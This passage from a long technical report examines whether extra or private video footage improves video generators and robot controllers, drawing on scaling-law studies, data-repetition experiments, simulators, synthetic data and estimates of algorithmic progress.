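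But the further reduction in loss available from longer training soon becomes small. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, going from 10 million to 20 million samples lowers the fitted loss by about 0.002. Doubling the model's parameters would lower it by about 0.003 for roughly the same extra computation, which fits the team's other finding that larger compute budgets favour larger models.

*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, by researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and two universities, puts both quantities into one formula:

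L(T, N) = (T_c/T)^0.2917 + (N_c/N)^0.3188 + 0.4856

T is the number of training tokens, and T_c and N_c are fitted constants. The researchers based the formula on models of up to 260 million parameters, and it predicted the loss of a model four times larger to within 0.03 per cent. They also found that with ten times the computation, the model should be only about 2.6 times larger, and most of the remaining computation should go into longer training. They warn that the results may not hold for larger models or higher resolutions. Besnier and colleagues add that the Kuaishou team used pre-trained models, which may have biased the measurements.

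The Kuaishou paper describes T as the size of the dataset, but a developer could reach the same T with less unique footage by repeating clips. T therefore measures the total footage used in training, counting repeats.

### The same training with less footage

Besnier and colleagues trained a model with 135 million parameters on pools of footage ranging from the full 5,500 hours down to 5.5, using the same number of training samples for each pool. After 12.5 million samples, the loss was 0.0939 with all the footage and 0.0980 with 55 hours, even though the model had gone through the 55-hour pool almost 200 times. With 5.5 hours, repeated close to 2,000 times, the loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that repetition does so little harm because the training program mixes each clip with fresh noise on every pass.

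Access to footage was not what limited this model. According to the size formula, doubling its parameters would lower the loss by about 0.005, while a hundred times as much footage lowered it by 0.0041.

The result is less informative about the models that companies sell. The team's largest model has 67 times as many parameters as the one tested. The clips are short, at 320 by 416 pixels and nine frames a second, and all show the view from the front of a car. The validation trips come from the same countries in the same proportions as the training trips, so a model that has learned ordinary streets from 55 hours of video will do well on them. Besnier and colleagues expect new footage to matter again for larger models trained for longer, because their training would repeat the same clips many more times.

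In *VidaForge* (2026), researchers in Shanghai found a benefit from new clips much sooner. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model from scratch on about 580,000 different clips, once each, and compared it with models trained twice on a random half of them. Training on the full set gave a score of 60.6 on VBench, a collection of automatic tests of how good a video looks and how well it matches its description, while training on the random halves gave 59.5 on average. The difference is small given only three runs of each, and the models were still too early in training to produce coherent videos consistently. However, a model that learns to recognise actions instead of generating video also did better with more distinct clips.

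About half of the clips in the full set had failed the researchers' software filters, which reject near-duplicates and clips with dull exposure, weak motion, low aesthetic scores or on-screen text. In all three runs, training on the full set still beat training twice on only the approved clips, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. New clips that had failed the filters apparently helped more than a second pass over clips that had passed. Strict filters may therefore discard amateur video that would help, at least early in training.

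In *VidaForge*, the training sets that gave the lowest validation loss did not give the best VBench scores. This makes the flat curve in the driving study harder to interpret, since a model can get worse in ways viewers would notice while its loss barely changes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar scenes

The clearest evidence that unique footage matters comes from an older experiment with simulated video. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video generators learn physical laws or imitate examples. They used simple two-dimensional scenes so that they could check the results exactly.

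In one experiment, objects such as balls, bars and jars fell and collided. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. The researchers trained the same model on 6, 30 or 60 of these combinations, with 100,000 videos of each, and tested it on ten combinations that were not in its training data. People judged which of the generated videos broke the laws of physics. Every run used 256 million samples, so only the amount of unique video differed between runs.

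| Combinations in training | Unique videos | Passes through the set | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | about 430 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | about 85 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | about 43 | 2% | 10% |

When Kang and colleagues used ten times as much footage, failures on new combinations fell from two-thirds to a tenth, but results on familiar combinations hardly improved. If they had tested only familiar combinations, they would have reached much the same conclusion as the driving study, that more footage hardly helps. A driving model trained on only 55 hours of footage might likewise do well on ordinary streets but badly on a combination missing from that footage, such as an overturned lorry in snow.

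The number of videos and the number of combinations rose together in this experiment, so it can't show which of them helped. The team separated the two in another experiment. They trained models on 200,000 videos of a ball moving at constant speed, but left out all the middle speeds. When a test video began with a ball at a middle speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled the training examples. Predictions improved when the team replaced some of the training videos with ones from the missing range, so variety helped even though the total number of videos stayed the same.

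More footage did not help when the test cases fell entirely outside the range of the training videos. Trained on 3 million videos, the largest model in the main comparison had an average speed error of 0.012 on balls like those in its training set, close to the 0.010 that comes from the measuring method alone. For balls of unfamiliar sizes or speeds, the error was 0.427, and increasing the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos did not steadily reduce it.

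Kang and colleagues think the models copy the closest training example, matching colour first, then size, speed and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model that started from a red square turned it into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests of that kind.

In *Moving Alphabet*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar effects with letters drifting across a black screen. A model trained only on scenes with three letters gave a lone letter the right colour just 38 per cent of the time. With the same total amount of video, models trained on an equal mix of one-, two- and three-letter scenes matched or beat models trained on just one of these scene types, even on that type.

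The same experiments show that training also depends on accurate descriptions of the footage. Models trained with faulty captions needed up to two to four times as much computation to reach the same loss, and wrong details did more harm than missing ones. Phone clips rarely come with descriptions, so part of their value would depend on the software that captions them.

### More video of the same task

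Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, tested what happens when new video never runs out. They used a simulator to produce videos of a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube that starts solved and goes through nine turns specified in the prompt. The camera shows three of the six faces, so the model must track stickers that move out of sight. A frame counts as correct only if all 12 visible stickers have the right colour after a turn. The researchers trained models of seven sizes on up to 8 million videos and used each video only once, so the amount of unique footage grew with the amount of training.

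A model with 120 million parameters got 48.11 per cent of frames right after training on 5 million videos and 49.33 per cent after 8 million. The test consisted of 100 videos with nine turns each, so the improvement was 11 frames out of 900, which could easily be chance. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, improved from 71.0 to 83.7 per cent over the same stretch of training. Its much larger gain supports the expectation in the driving study that bigger models will need more footage.

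The loss was a poor guide to which model was more accurate. After 1.5 million videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower loss than one with 70 million parameters, but it got 3.67 per cent of frames right, compared with 41 per cent for the smaller model. Within a single model, loss and accuracy improved roughly together. Models learned early on to draw a convincing cube, and most of the later training went into getting the colours right. A sticker of the wrong colour makes the answer wrong but adds little to the error averaged over the whole picture.

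Accuracy is also much harder to forecast than loss. When Guo and colleagues extended their curves to estimate the computation needed for 98 per cent accuracy, they got either 7.5 times or about 135,000 times the amount behind the 83.7 per cent result, depending on which part of the curve they used. They call these figures illustrations, and the estimates are too uncertain to guide purchases of footage.

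Two changes to the training material helped far more than adding videos. First, the researchers also trained a 20-million-parameter model to predict the colours of all 24 stickers and fed its predictions back into the video generator. With the same 3 million videos, accuracy rose from 31.1 to 67.3 per cent. A video-only model needed 550 million parameters and 30 times the computation to do as well. Second, they added a view of the three hidden faces, which raised the accuracy of a 270-million-parameter model from 35 to 93 per cent, even though it now had to get 24 stickers right in each frame instead of 12.

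A model can learn the rules of the cube far more efficiently from lists of colours than from pictures. A tiny model trained on 100,000 sequences of colour lists correctly predicted the visible stickers after 20 turns at least 94 per cent of the time.

Real footage has no simulator to supply such labels, and Guo and colleagues accept that their hand-made ones may not work elsewhere. Extra camera views are more practical. A developer that commissions video of people cooking might gain more from filming each kitchen from two sides than from filming twice as many kitchens, at least if it wants the model to track objects that go out of sight.

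### Physical tests since 2024

Newer results on whether generators can learn physical laws are more encouraging than those of Kang and colleagues. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six pre-trained generators, including Wan, on 5,206 simulated 12-second videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, only about 17 hours in total. Before this, none of the generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards, all six reproduced resonance, the strong swinging that occurs when the shaking matches the lamp's natural rhythm.

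Five of them also reproduced the subtler law that a pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, about 7 per cent longer at 60 degrees than at 10. The training videos contained hardly any trace of this effect, and nothing in the training procedure specified it.

Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while these generators had already trained on large amounts of general video. That difference may explain the better result, although Li and colleagues did not test this. If so, broad footage could be valuable because it lets a model learn a specific motion from a few hours of examples.

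When Li and colleagues gave the same generators a single picture of a lamp held out at 60 degrees, only Wan made it swing, and only in three of four attempts. Hunyuan's lamp stayed at an angle. When given two seconds of earlier motion, five of the six generators made the lamp swing correctly. The models had learned the law but often could not infer from a still picture that it applied.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) supports this interpretation with experiments showing that a generator's internal activity can reveal whether a motion is physically plausible even when the video it produces is not. More footage may not be the best way to fix such errors, since the model has already learned something it doesn't use.

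Video generators still commonly make basic physical errors. *Principia* (2026) includes a generated video in which a third ball appears during a simple falling test, and others in which blocks change shape as they slide, though some generators handle the sliding test correctly. Larger models do not always produce more accurate physics. In *PhysVid* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model with special guidance about physics scored about a third higher for physical common sense than the 14-billion-parameter Wan model on one benchmark, but only 5 to 8 per cent higher on a newer version of that benchmark.

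In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), researchers trained the video generator Wan on up to 500,000 extra examples of visual puzzles. Its score on familiar kinds of puzzle rose from 0.41 to 0.77 at 400,000 examples and then levelled off. Its score on unfamiliar kinds rose from 0.33 to 0.61, so some of what it learned carried over to new tasks, but that score was still about 0.15 lower. The researchers conclude that more examples of the same tasks will not close the gap.

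### Private against public footage

None of these experiments compares private footage with public footage, and no published study seems to have done so while keeping everything else equal. Developers that have both kinds tend to mix them. *Goku* (2025), for example, trained a video generator on 11 million public clips and 25 million in-house ones, so we can't tell from the model's quality how much the in-house clips contributed.

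The driving study comes closest to showing what more footage does. NATIX collected the study's footage privately, and Besnier and colleagues had about three times as much video as the developers of Vista and GEM, two earlier driving models. On a public test set, their largest model scored 25.5 on a measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones, while Vista scored 89.4 (lower is better). But the two models were also trained differently. Vista's developers retrained only part of a general video generator, while Besnier and colleagues trained their own from scratch and then adjusted all of it to the test set's style. The extra footage probably helped, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

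A fair test would use equal hours of phone and YouTube footage, apply the same filters and captioning software to both, and train identical models on the same number of samples. The researchers would then have to test both models on held-back footage of each kind. They should also train a model on a mixture of both, since private clips might be most useful for filling gaps in the public footage.

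An experiment comparing phone clips with YouTube clips would not need a giant computing budget. *VidaForge* completed 24 training runs with what it describes as academic resources, and this comparison would take fewer. A university would have much more trouble obtaining a few thousand hours of private video from people who have agreed to its use. Google and Meta already store enormous amounts of private video, but neither seems to have published such a comparison.

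## What more first-person footage does for robots

Extra footage helps robots more clearly than it helps video generators, provided it is first-person video of people using their hands. Since February 2026, several groups have trained robot controllers on between a hundred and a million hours of such video, and more hours gave better results in every study. The case for opening private archives is weaker, because much of the video came from the internet and some groups gained as much by choosing or processing their footage better as by adding more.

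### Why robots learn from people's hands

A robot that handles objects needs examples of where to grip a mug and when to let go. The most direct examples come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the robot's camera images and movements. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists the main public collections. DROID's 350 hours took 50 people a year to record, and AgiBot World used 100 robots to collect just under 3,000 hours. All public robot recordings total about 20,000 hours. Even a cheap teleoperation station costs about $20,000.

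A head-mounted camera is much cheaper than a remotely controlled robot and records roughly what a camera on the robot's head would. One public collection, Egocentric-100K, contains over 100,000 hours of video from 14,228 factory workers. Another, HumanNet, gathered more than 800,000 hours of first-person video from the web, so the web holds more of this material than the trade in commissioned chore videos suggests. People also get more done in an hour than a robot under remote control. In *HumanScale*, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate movement sequences, compared with 8,000 in 100 hours of robot recordings.

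### From video to robot controller

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, describe a typical procedure. First, hand-tracking software estimates where each wrist is in every frame, which way it points, and how far apart the thumb and index finger are. The result is eight numbers per hand: three for position, four for orientation and one for opening. The opening g depends on the distance d between the fingertips:

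g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

If the fingertips are 1 cm apart when the hand is closed and 11 cm apart when it is open, a gap of 6 cm gives g = 0.5. The same 16 numbers can describe a robot with two grippers, so a model that learns to predict them from human video can later predict them for a robot.

The team then attaches a second network, which handles movement, to a version of the video generator Wan. The combined model learns to predict the next few frames and the next hand movements from a single frame and a written instruction. It learns by removing noise, as a video generator does.

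After this pre-training, the model trains on the robot's own recordings, usually 50 demonstrations of each task. This second stage, called post-training, adapts the model to the robot's arms and cameras. The finished controller observes the scene, plans 32 small movements, carries out the first 24, and then observes the scene again.

Some groups start from a model that understands pictures and text, rather than from a video generator. Nvidia's *EgoScale* does this, and can add an intermediate training stage using about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks, filmed with matching cameras. After that stage, the robot folded shirts successfully 88 per cent of the time with only one robot demonstration of the task and 100 human ones.

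### From a hundred hours to a million

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and measured how well each predicted hand movements in videos held back from training. The lowest loss for each amount of footage fits the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D)

with an R² of 0.9983, where R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line and 1 is a perfect match. The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula only works if D is in thousands. Otherwise the loss at 20,000 hours would be negative, which is impossible for a squared error. With D in thousands, the loss falls from 0.024 to 0.015, and each doubling of the footage lowers it by about 0.002. The line must flatten eventually, because it would reach zero at about 3 million hours. Five points are also rather few for a law, however neatly they line up.

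The robot's average score on five tasks, including card sorting and unscrewing bottle caps, also rose, from 0.30 to 0.71, with partial credit for unfinished work. The models trained on only 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video soon stopped improving or got worse as training continued, so further passes over the same video could not replace new video. In the driving study, by contrast, a small model did almost as well on 55 hours as on 5,500.

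*HumanScale* compares pre-training on human video with pre-training on robot recordings, using up to 5,000 hours of each. The team then trained every model on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations and measured its error in predicting a robot's movements. On the 15 tasks in those demonstrations, the two sources worked about equally well. On 25 other tasks, the error fell from 0.0234 with 100 hours of human video to 0.0204 with 5,000, but stayed near 0.025 however many hours of robot recordings the team used. The researchers think this is because the robot recordings show too few places and activities. They kept the test tasks out of the robot recordings but describe no such check for the human video, so the models trained on human video may have had an advantage.

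In tests on a real robot, the model trained on human video beat one with no human or robot pre-training by 52.5 and 90 percentage points, though the paper's abstract suggests the comparison was with robot recordings. *Open-HumanWAM*, by largely the same team, later made that comparison in simulation. Robot recordings had a slight advantage at 100 hours when the surroundings changed, but human video led from 500 hours onwards.

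The main experiment in *Open-HumanWAM* covers 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 attempts at each. The robot practised in plain scenes and was tested in those scenes, in scenes with new backgrounds and tabletops, and in scenes where the lighting, clutter and table height changed as well. Human video made a difference when the surroundings changed. It made little difference in the plain scenes, where the better of two model designs succeeded 87 to 89 per cent of the time with any amount of human video and 87.9 per cent with none.

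| Human video (hours) | Success with new backgrounds | Success with everything varied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

The improvement was still strong at 50,000 hours, but training exposure could have risen sixteenfold along with the amount of unique footage, because the researchers used batches of 512 samples for the smallest collection and 8,192 for the largest. They varied the batch size because small collections stop being useful early, and they compared each model at its best point in training, which makes the comparison fairer.

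In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased the amount of human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four stages, while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Success on four real tasks rose at each stage, from 50 to 65 per cent overall. Longer training can't explain this rise. The total improvement was 12 more successes in 80 attempts, so the gain at each stage is uncertain.

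The largest experiment, and the hardest to check, is by Dyna Robotics (2026), a company whose robots work in hotels and laundromats. It announced in August that it had pre-trained a model, DYNA-2, on more than a million hours of first-person video and no robot recordings. According to its press release, performance improves "smoothly and predictably", and success on manufacturing tasks rose from 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent.

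According to a robotics newsletter, *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, that rise occurred on one task. On a set of 14 tasks, the overall score was 20 per cent with 1,000 hours of video, 28 with 10,000, 45 with 100,000 and 53 with a million. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0 per cent up to 100,000 hours, then reached 90 per cent at a million. If the lockbox is one of the 14 tasks and the overall score is a plain average, it accounts for 6.4 of the last 8 points, and the other 13 tasks improved by less than 2 points on average. The lockbox results at 100,000 hours would have given nobody a reason to buy the next 900,000.

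Dyna ran and scored these tests itself and has released neither the model nor the data. However, *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, also reports scores that were still rising at its largest scale, about 53,000 hours. So many groups are probably not all wrong about the direction of the trend.

Robot recordings remain necessary even with human video. In another experiment, *Open-HumanWAM* trained a model on both and tested it on simulated tasks it hadn't practised. Increasing the robot recordings from about 2,000 to 14,600 hours raised success from 2.8 to 11.5 per cent. Then adding 45,900 hours of human video raised it only to 13.9 per cent. On a real robot, the same human video helped more, raising success across 20 tasks from 20 to 30.5 per cent.

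### What ten times as much footage costs

*Open-HumanWAM* summarises its results with the formula

SR = a + b·log₁₀(H)

SR is the success rate in per cent, H is the number of hours, and a is a constant. Because log₁₀ H rises by 1 whenever H grows tenfold, b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in hours adds to the success rate. For the simpler of the two model designs, b was 4.43 in plain scenes, 15.88 with new backgrounds and 10.24 with everything varied.

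Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours of video therefore adds about ten points in the hardest test. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds about ten more, but takes ten times as much new video. The table shows what each step would cost at $10 to $40 an hour, the going rate for chore videos.

| Increase in hours | New footage (hours) | Cost | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | $9,000 to $36,000 | $880 to $3,500 |
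| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | $90,000 to $360,000 | $8,800 to $35,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 90,000 | $900,000 to $3.6 million | $88,000 to $350,000 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 900,000 | $9 million to $36 million | $880,000 to $3.5 million |

The researchers fitted this line only up to 10,000 hours, so the last two rows are extrapolations. They are plausible, since the better design gained almost 11 points between 5,000 and 50,000 hours. A company that hopes to sell thousands of robots might well pay for the amount of footage in the third row, and perhaps the fourth.

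But more footage alone is not a practical way to make robots reliable. The better design succeeded 42.9 per cent of the time after 50,000 hours. If its success rate kept rising by about 11 percentage points with each tenfold increase in footage, it would need roughly 10 billion hours to reach 100 per cent, about four times the running time of everything on YouTube.

Human video recovers part of its cost by reducing the number of robot demonstrations needed. In tests with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video did better after 5 demonstrations of each task than a model without human video did after 50. The same footage also helps with every task and can be used for several kinds of robot, while a demonstration mostly helps with one task.

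### Labels and processing

According to the newsletter, Dyna tracked people's hands and turned their movements into labels, although its press release describes the method as training on "pure video". Other studies suggest that such labels are essential. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, adding human video without labels raised the success rate from 50 to 52.5 per cent, or two more successes in 80 attempts. Labels for arm movements raised it to 56.3 per cent, and labels for finger movements to 65 per cent.

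*Open-HumanWAM* reports similar results from 1,000 hours of video. With new backgrounds, the success rate was 13 per cent when the model learned only to predict the video, and 34.8 per cent when about half the footage also had movement labels.

Consistent labels also matter. Datasets measure hand positions from different reference points, and converting them all to one system raised success in the hardest test from 18 to 26.4 per cent with the same footage. That is most of the improvement that ten times as many hours of footage would bring.

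Varying the colours and brightness of the robot demonstrations during training was even cheaper and seems to have helped more. With 1,000 hours of human video, the better model design succeeded 28.6 per cent of the time in the hardest test. With the variation added, it succeeded between 51.5 and 54.1 per cent of the time, depending on how the team initialised part of the network. Without the variation, the same design reached only 42.9 per cent with 50,000 hours. These were separate experiments, so other details may have differed, and varying the colours prepares a robot for exactly the kind of test that followed. Still, a developer with 1,000 hours of video should try this before buying another 49,000. By the standard set out at the start, access to footage was not what limited this model.

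### Does the footage have to be private?

The 50,000 hours of video used in *Open-HumanWAM* came from public collections, including 40,744 hours of internet video from HumanNet. *HumanScale* took all its human video from HumanNet. Researchers can therefore make considerable progress without private archives.

Internet video needs more sorting than recorded demonstrations. The team discarded more than half of its initial HumanNet hours because hands were out of view, the tracking was unreliable or little was happening. It kept 98 per cent of Gen-HumanEgo, a set of recorded human demonstrations.

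Dyna got its video from unnamed data partners and its own operations, and JD recorded over 20,000 of its 53,000 hours itself. Both companies evidently thought it was worth going beyond public datasets, but neither seems to have tested whether its own footage worked better than the same number of hours of public footage.

The best argument for private footage is its variety. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of variety with two series of training sets from one collection. In the first series, the number of tasks and places grew with the hours of footage, from 62 tasks in 222 scenes at 100 hours to 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes at 5,000 hours. In the second, every set covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes, so extra hours only added more examples. For each tenfold increase in hours, success rose 4.7 points more in the first series than in the second in tests with new backgrounds, and 4.5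 points more in tests with everything varied.

The researchers conclude that developers should increase variety and hours together. But both series end with the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper line mainly means that the narrow sets started lower. Judging by the slopes, 100 hours spread over 2,288 tasks beat 100 hours spread over 62 by about 8 points in the harder tests. A developer that can collect only 100 hours should therefore film a few minutes in each of thousands of places, rather than have the same people repeat a task in the same room.

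Private homes offer more variety than any film set, but existing private video is mostly unsuitable for training robots. Someone filming with a phone has one hand on the phone and usually points it at other people, and a security camera films from the ceiling. The filters in *Open-HumanWAM* would probably reject most of this material. Recordings from smart glasses are an exception.

Newer methods may make more first-person footage usable. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* keeps clips that lack movement labels because software can't track the hands reliably. One network compresses the change between two successive frames into a short code, called a latent action. Another is trained to rebuild the second frame from the first frame and the code. The codes then serve as the missing labels. *DreamDojo*, a model trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video, uses latent actions for the same reason. Neither project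 shows that ordinary phone clips would help a robot.

A developer may need very little footage to train a robot for a single task. In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a controller from scratch for each of four tasks, including unstacking cups and watering flowers, using video from a person wearing camera glasses. They used no robot recordings and no large video collection. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time with 15 minutes of video per task, and 92.5 per cent with 30 minutes. An established method trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation succeeded 51 per cent of the time.

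Telling the controller where the hands and objects were helped more than making the training images look like the test images. In the flower-watering task, a controller given only the raw video succeeded 7.5 per cent of the time. Replacing the human video with pictures of the robot, so that training and test images matched, raised this to only 32.5 per cent. Adding the positions of the hands and objects relative to each other to the raw video raised it to 85 per cent.

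The method needs glasses that track hands accurately, works only with simple grippers, and struggles with tasks that need precision finer than about a centimetre. Each new task also needs its own video, so 10,000 tasks at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours. But a company that wants a robot for one job on its packing line could film that job in an afternoon, without access to anyone else's video.

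## Repetition, simulation and better methods as substitutes

A developer that can't get more footage can train repeatedly on what it has, make new video with a simulator or another model, or look for methods that learn more from each clip. The better these substitutes work, the less a private archive is worth. Most of the evidence about these substitutes comes from language models.

### Repeating the same data

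Until a few years ago, most developers of large language models trained on each text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition by training more than 400 models on text collections of different sizes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

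Further passes helped less and less. The team described the decline with the formula

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, E is the number of passes over them, and D′ is the amount of fresh data that would be as useful as the repeated data. R\* measures how slowly repeats lose their value, and came out at about 15. D′ can't exceed (1 + R\*) times U however large E becomes, so repetition can make a dataset worth at most about 16 times its size in fresh data.

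In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted the same formula to diffusion language models and found an R\* of about 500. These models learn by repairing damaged examples, much as video generators do. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the rest.

| Passes over the data | Worth to an ordinary language model (R\* = 15) | Worth to a diffusion model (R\* = 500) |
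|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the dataset | 4.0 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 15.8 times |
| 100 | 16.0 times | 90.8 times |
| No limit | 16 times | 501 times |

The table somewhat overstates the difference, because Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated R\* for ordinary models at about 31. Their claim that repeated data is almost as good as fresh data for up to 100 passes is also extrapolated from curves fitted to datasets of at most 100 million tokens. But the difference appeared in the training runs too. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and was still improving.

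Diffusion models need more computation to achieve this. At the point where an ordinary model makes the best use of a single pass through the data, the diffusion model's loss was far higher, 10.65 against 7.07. The computation a diffusion model needs to catch up grows roughly with U^2.174, where U is the amount of unique text, so ten times as much text raises it about 150-fold. That makes diffusion a poor choice for a company with plenty of text. Video developers mostly don't face this choice, because they already usually train generators to remove noise.

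The noise probably explains why repetition does so little harm. An ordinary language model is trained to make the same prediction each time it reaches a given word in a given text, so it can eventually memorise the word instead of learning the patterns that predict it. Its loss on new text then rises, which researchers call overfitting. A model that removes noise rarely has the same target twice, because the noise changes on each pass. If one number in a clip is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the correct prediction is the difference, 1.2. If the noise is 0.3 on the next pass, the correct prediction is 0.5. Memorising the earlier answer wouldn't help, although a network that had memorised the whole clip could still work out the new one.

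Prabhudesai and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by training ordinary models on the same text in several token orders. With 16 orders, the loss came close to that of a diffusion model.

Later studies suggest that the ordinary models in this comparison had too little protection against overfitting. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. An ordinary model overfitted, but hiding random tokens in its input made it about as good as a diffusion model. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, worked better still. The model with dropout averaged 51.3 per cent on six tests, against 48.1 for the diffusion model and 46.8 for the ordinary model with neither change.

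Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. At the usual setting, a diffusion model had a lower loss than an ordinary one, 3.60 against 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the ordinary model had the lower loss, 3.42 against 3.48. Hiding random tokens then helped the ordinary model a little more, about as much as having 1.3 times the unique data.

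Adding noise to the training data doesn't remove the limit on repetition, either. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a small ordinary model did best after 16 passes over its data and then got steadily worse. When they replaced 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones, its best loss fell from 4.015 to 3.841 and came at pass 28, but the model still overfitted eventually.

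These results fit the suggestion by Besnier and colleagues that fresh noise helped their mid-sized driving model tolerate almost 200 passes over the same footage. Video developers may be able to repeat footage even more, since that model used a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value in these text experiments. But Xu and colleagues found that the penalty for having little unique data grows with model size, whereas in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula it is the same for every size. If the same is true for video, the largest generators will need new footage sooner than the driving model did.

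When one kind of data is scarce, adding a related kind can also help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing computer code into the training text could double the effective amount of data, even for tests of ordinary language alone. Still images might do the same for video, though that experiment doesn't show this.

### Simulators

A simulator is a program that stores the shape, position and material of every object in a scene, calculates how the objects move, and draws the result as a virtual camera would see it. It can produce as many videos as the developer has computing time for. Its labels, such as the position of a wrist, are exact because the program draws the picture from the same numbers. Software that tracks hands in real footage has to estimate that position, and often fails when a cupboard door blocks the view. A simulator can also film the same movement from six sides at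 no risk to anyone.

Exact labels can help more than extra videos. In the Rubik's Cube study by Guo and colleagues, predicting the sticker colours helped about as much as using 30 times as much computation. But somebody has to program everything a simulator shows, and a wet towel or a crowded market is much harder to program than a cube, whose rules are easy to write down. A model trained on a simplified simulation of a towel will learn the simplifications along with the movement.

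Simulated video therefore works better as an addition to real footage than as a replacement for it. In the swinging-lamp experiment, the generators had presumably already learned from general video what lamps and ceilings look like, so they only had to learn one motion from the simulator.

### Video made by other models

A developer can also generate new clips with an existing model and train on them. This doesn't require a programmer to write physical rules, but the labels are no longer exact, because the prompt serves as the caption and the clip may not match it. For example, a prompt for two falling balls may produce a video in which a third appears. Training on that clip with its incorrect caption can do more harm than leaving it out.

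The approach is weakest for rare, dangerous situations, which is where developers would most like to use it. Besnier and colleagues hope that generators can supply these scenes, which test cars could never safely film. But a generator trained on ordinary driving has few crashes to learn from, and Kang and colleagues found that generators tend to copy the closest example in their training data. A generated crash may look convincing and still show cars moving in ways that real cars don't.

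Training on a model's output can also narrow the range of scenes the next model learns to generate. Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows hail, and a developer generates 10,000 clips with the same odds. There is a 37 per cent chance that none shows hail, in which case a model trained only on those clips would have no examples of it. Generators may also favour common scenes. If each one produces hail only 80 per cent as often as it appears in its training set, and each new model trains only on the last one's output, hail falls to about a third of its original share after five rounds. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse.

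Keeping real footage in the mixture largely prevents the decline. In the same invented example, if real footage makes up half of every training set, the share of hail settles at about 83 per cent of its original level. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise says that purely synthetic data often works less well than a mixture with some human data.

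Throwing out bad generated clips also helps, because the person or program that rejects them adds information the generator lacked. This works best when checking an output is easier than producing it. A computer can test code by running it, but it can't as easily tell whether spilt milk in a video has spread correctly.

Model-made video still depends on access to somebody's recordings, because the first generator had to learn from them. Developers may also be training on model-made video unintentionally, since a new scrape of YouTube will probably contain more AI-generated clips than an old one.

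### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure better methods by how much less computation a model needs to reach the same ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k·ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much scores improve with extra computation, and b rises as methods improve. The team estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, assuming that the models within each family were trained with the same recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

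The sixfold estimate is rough, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold depending on the LLaMA family and the statistical uncertainty. An earlier study covering 2012 to 2023 found a factor of three. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025, but a LessWrong commenter objects that most of that result comes from a few unusually wasteful models, such as Grok 3, which make later models look very efficient by comparison.

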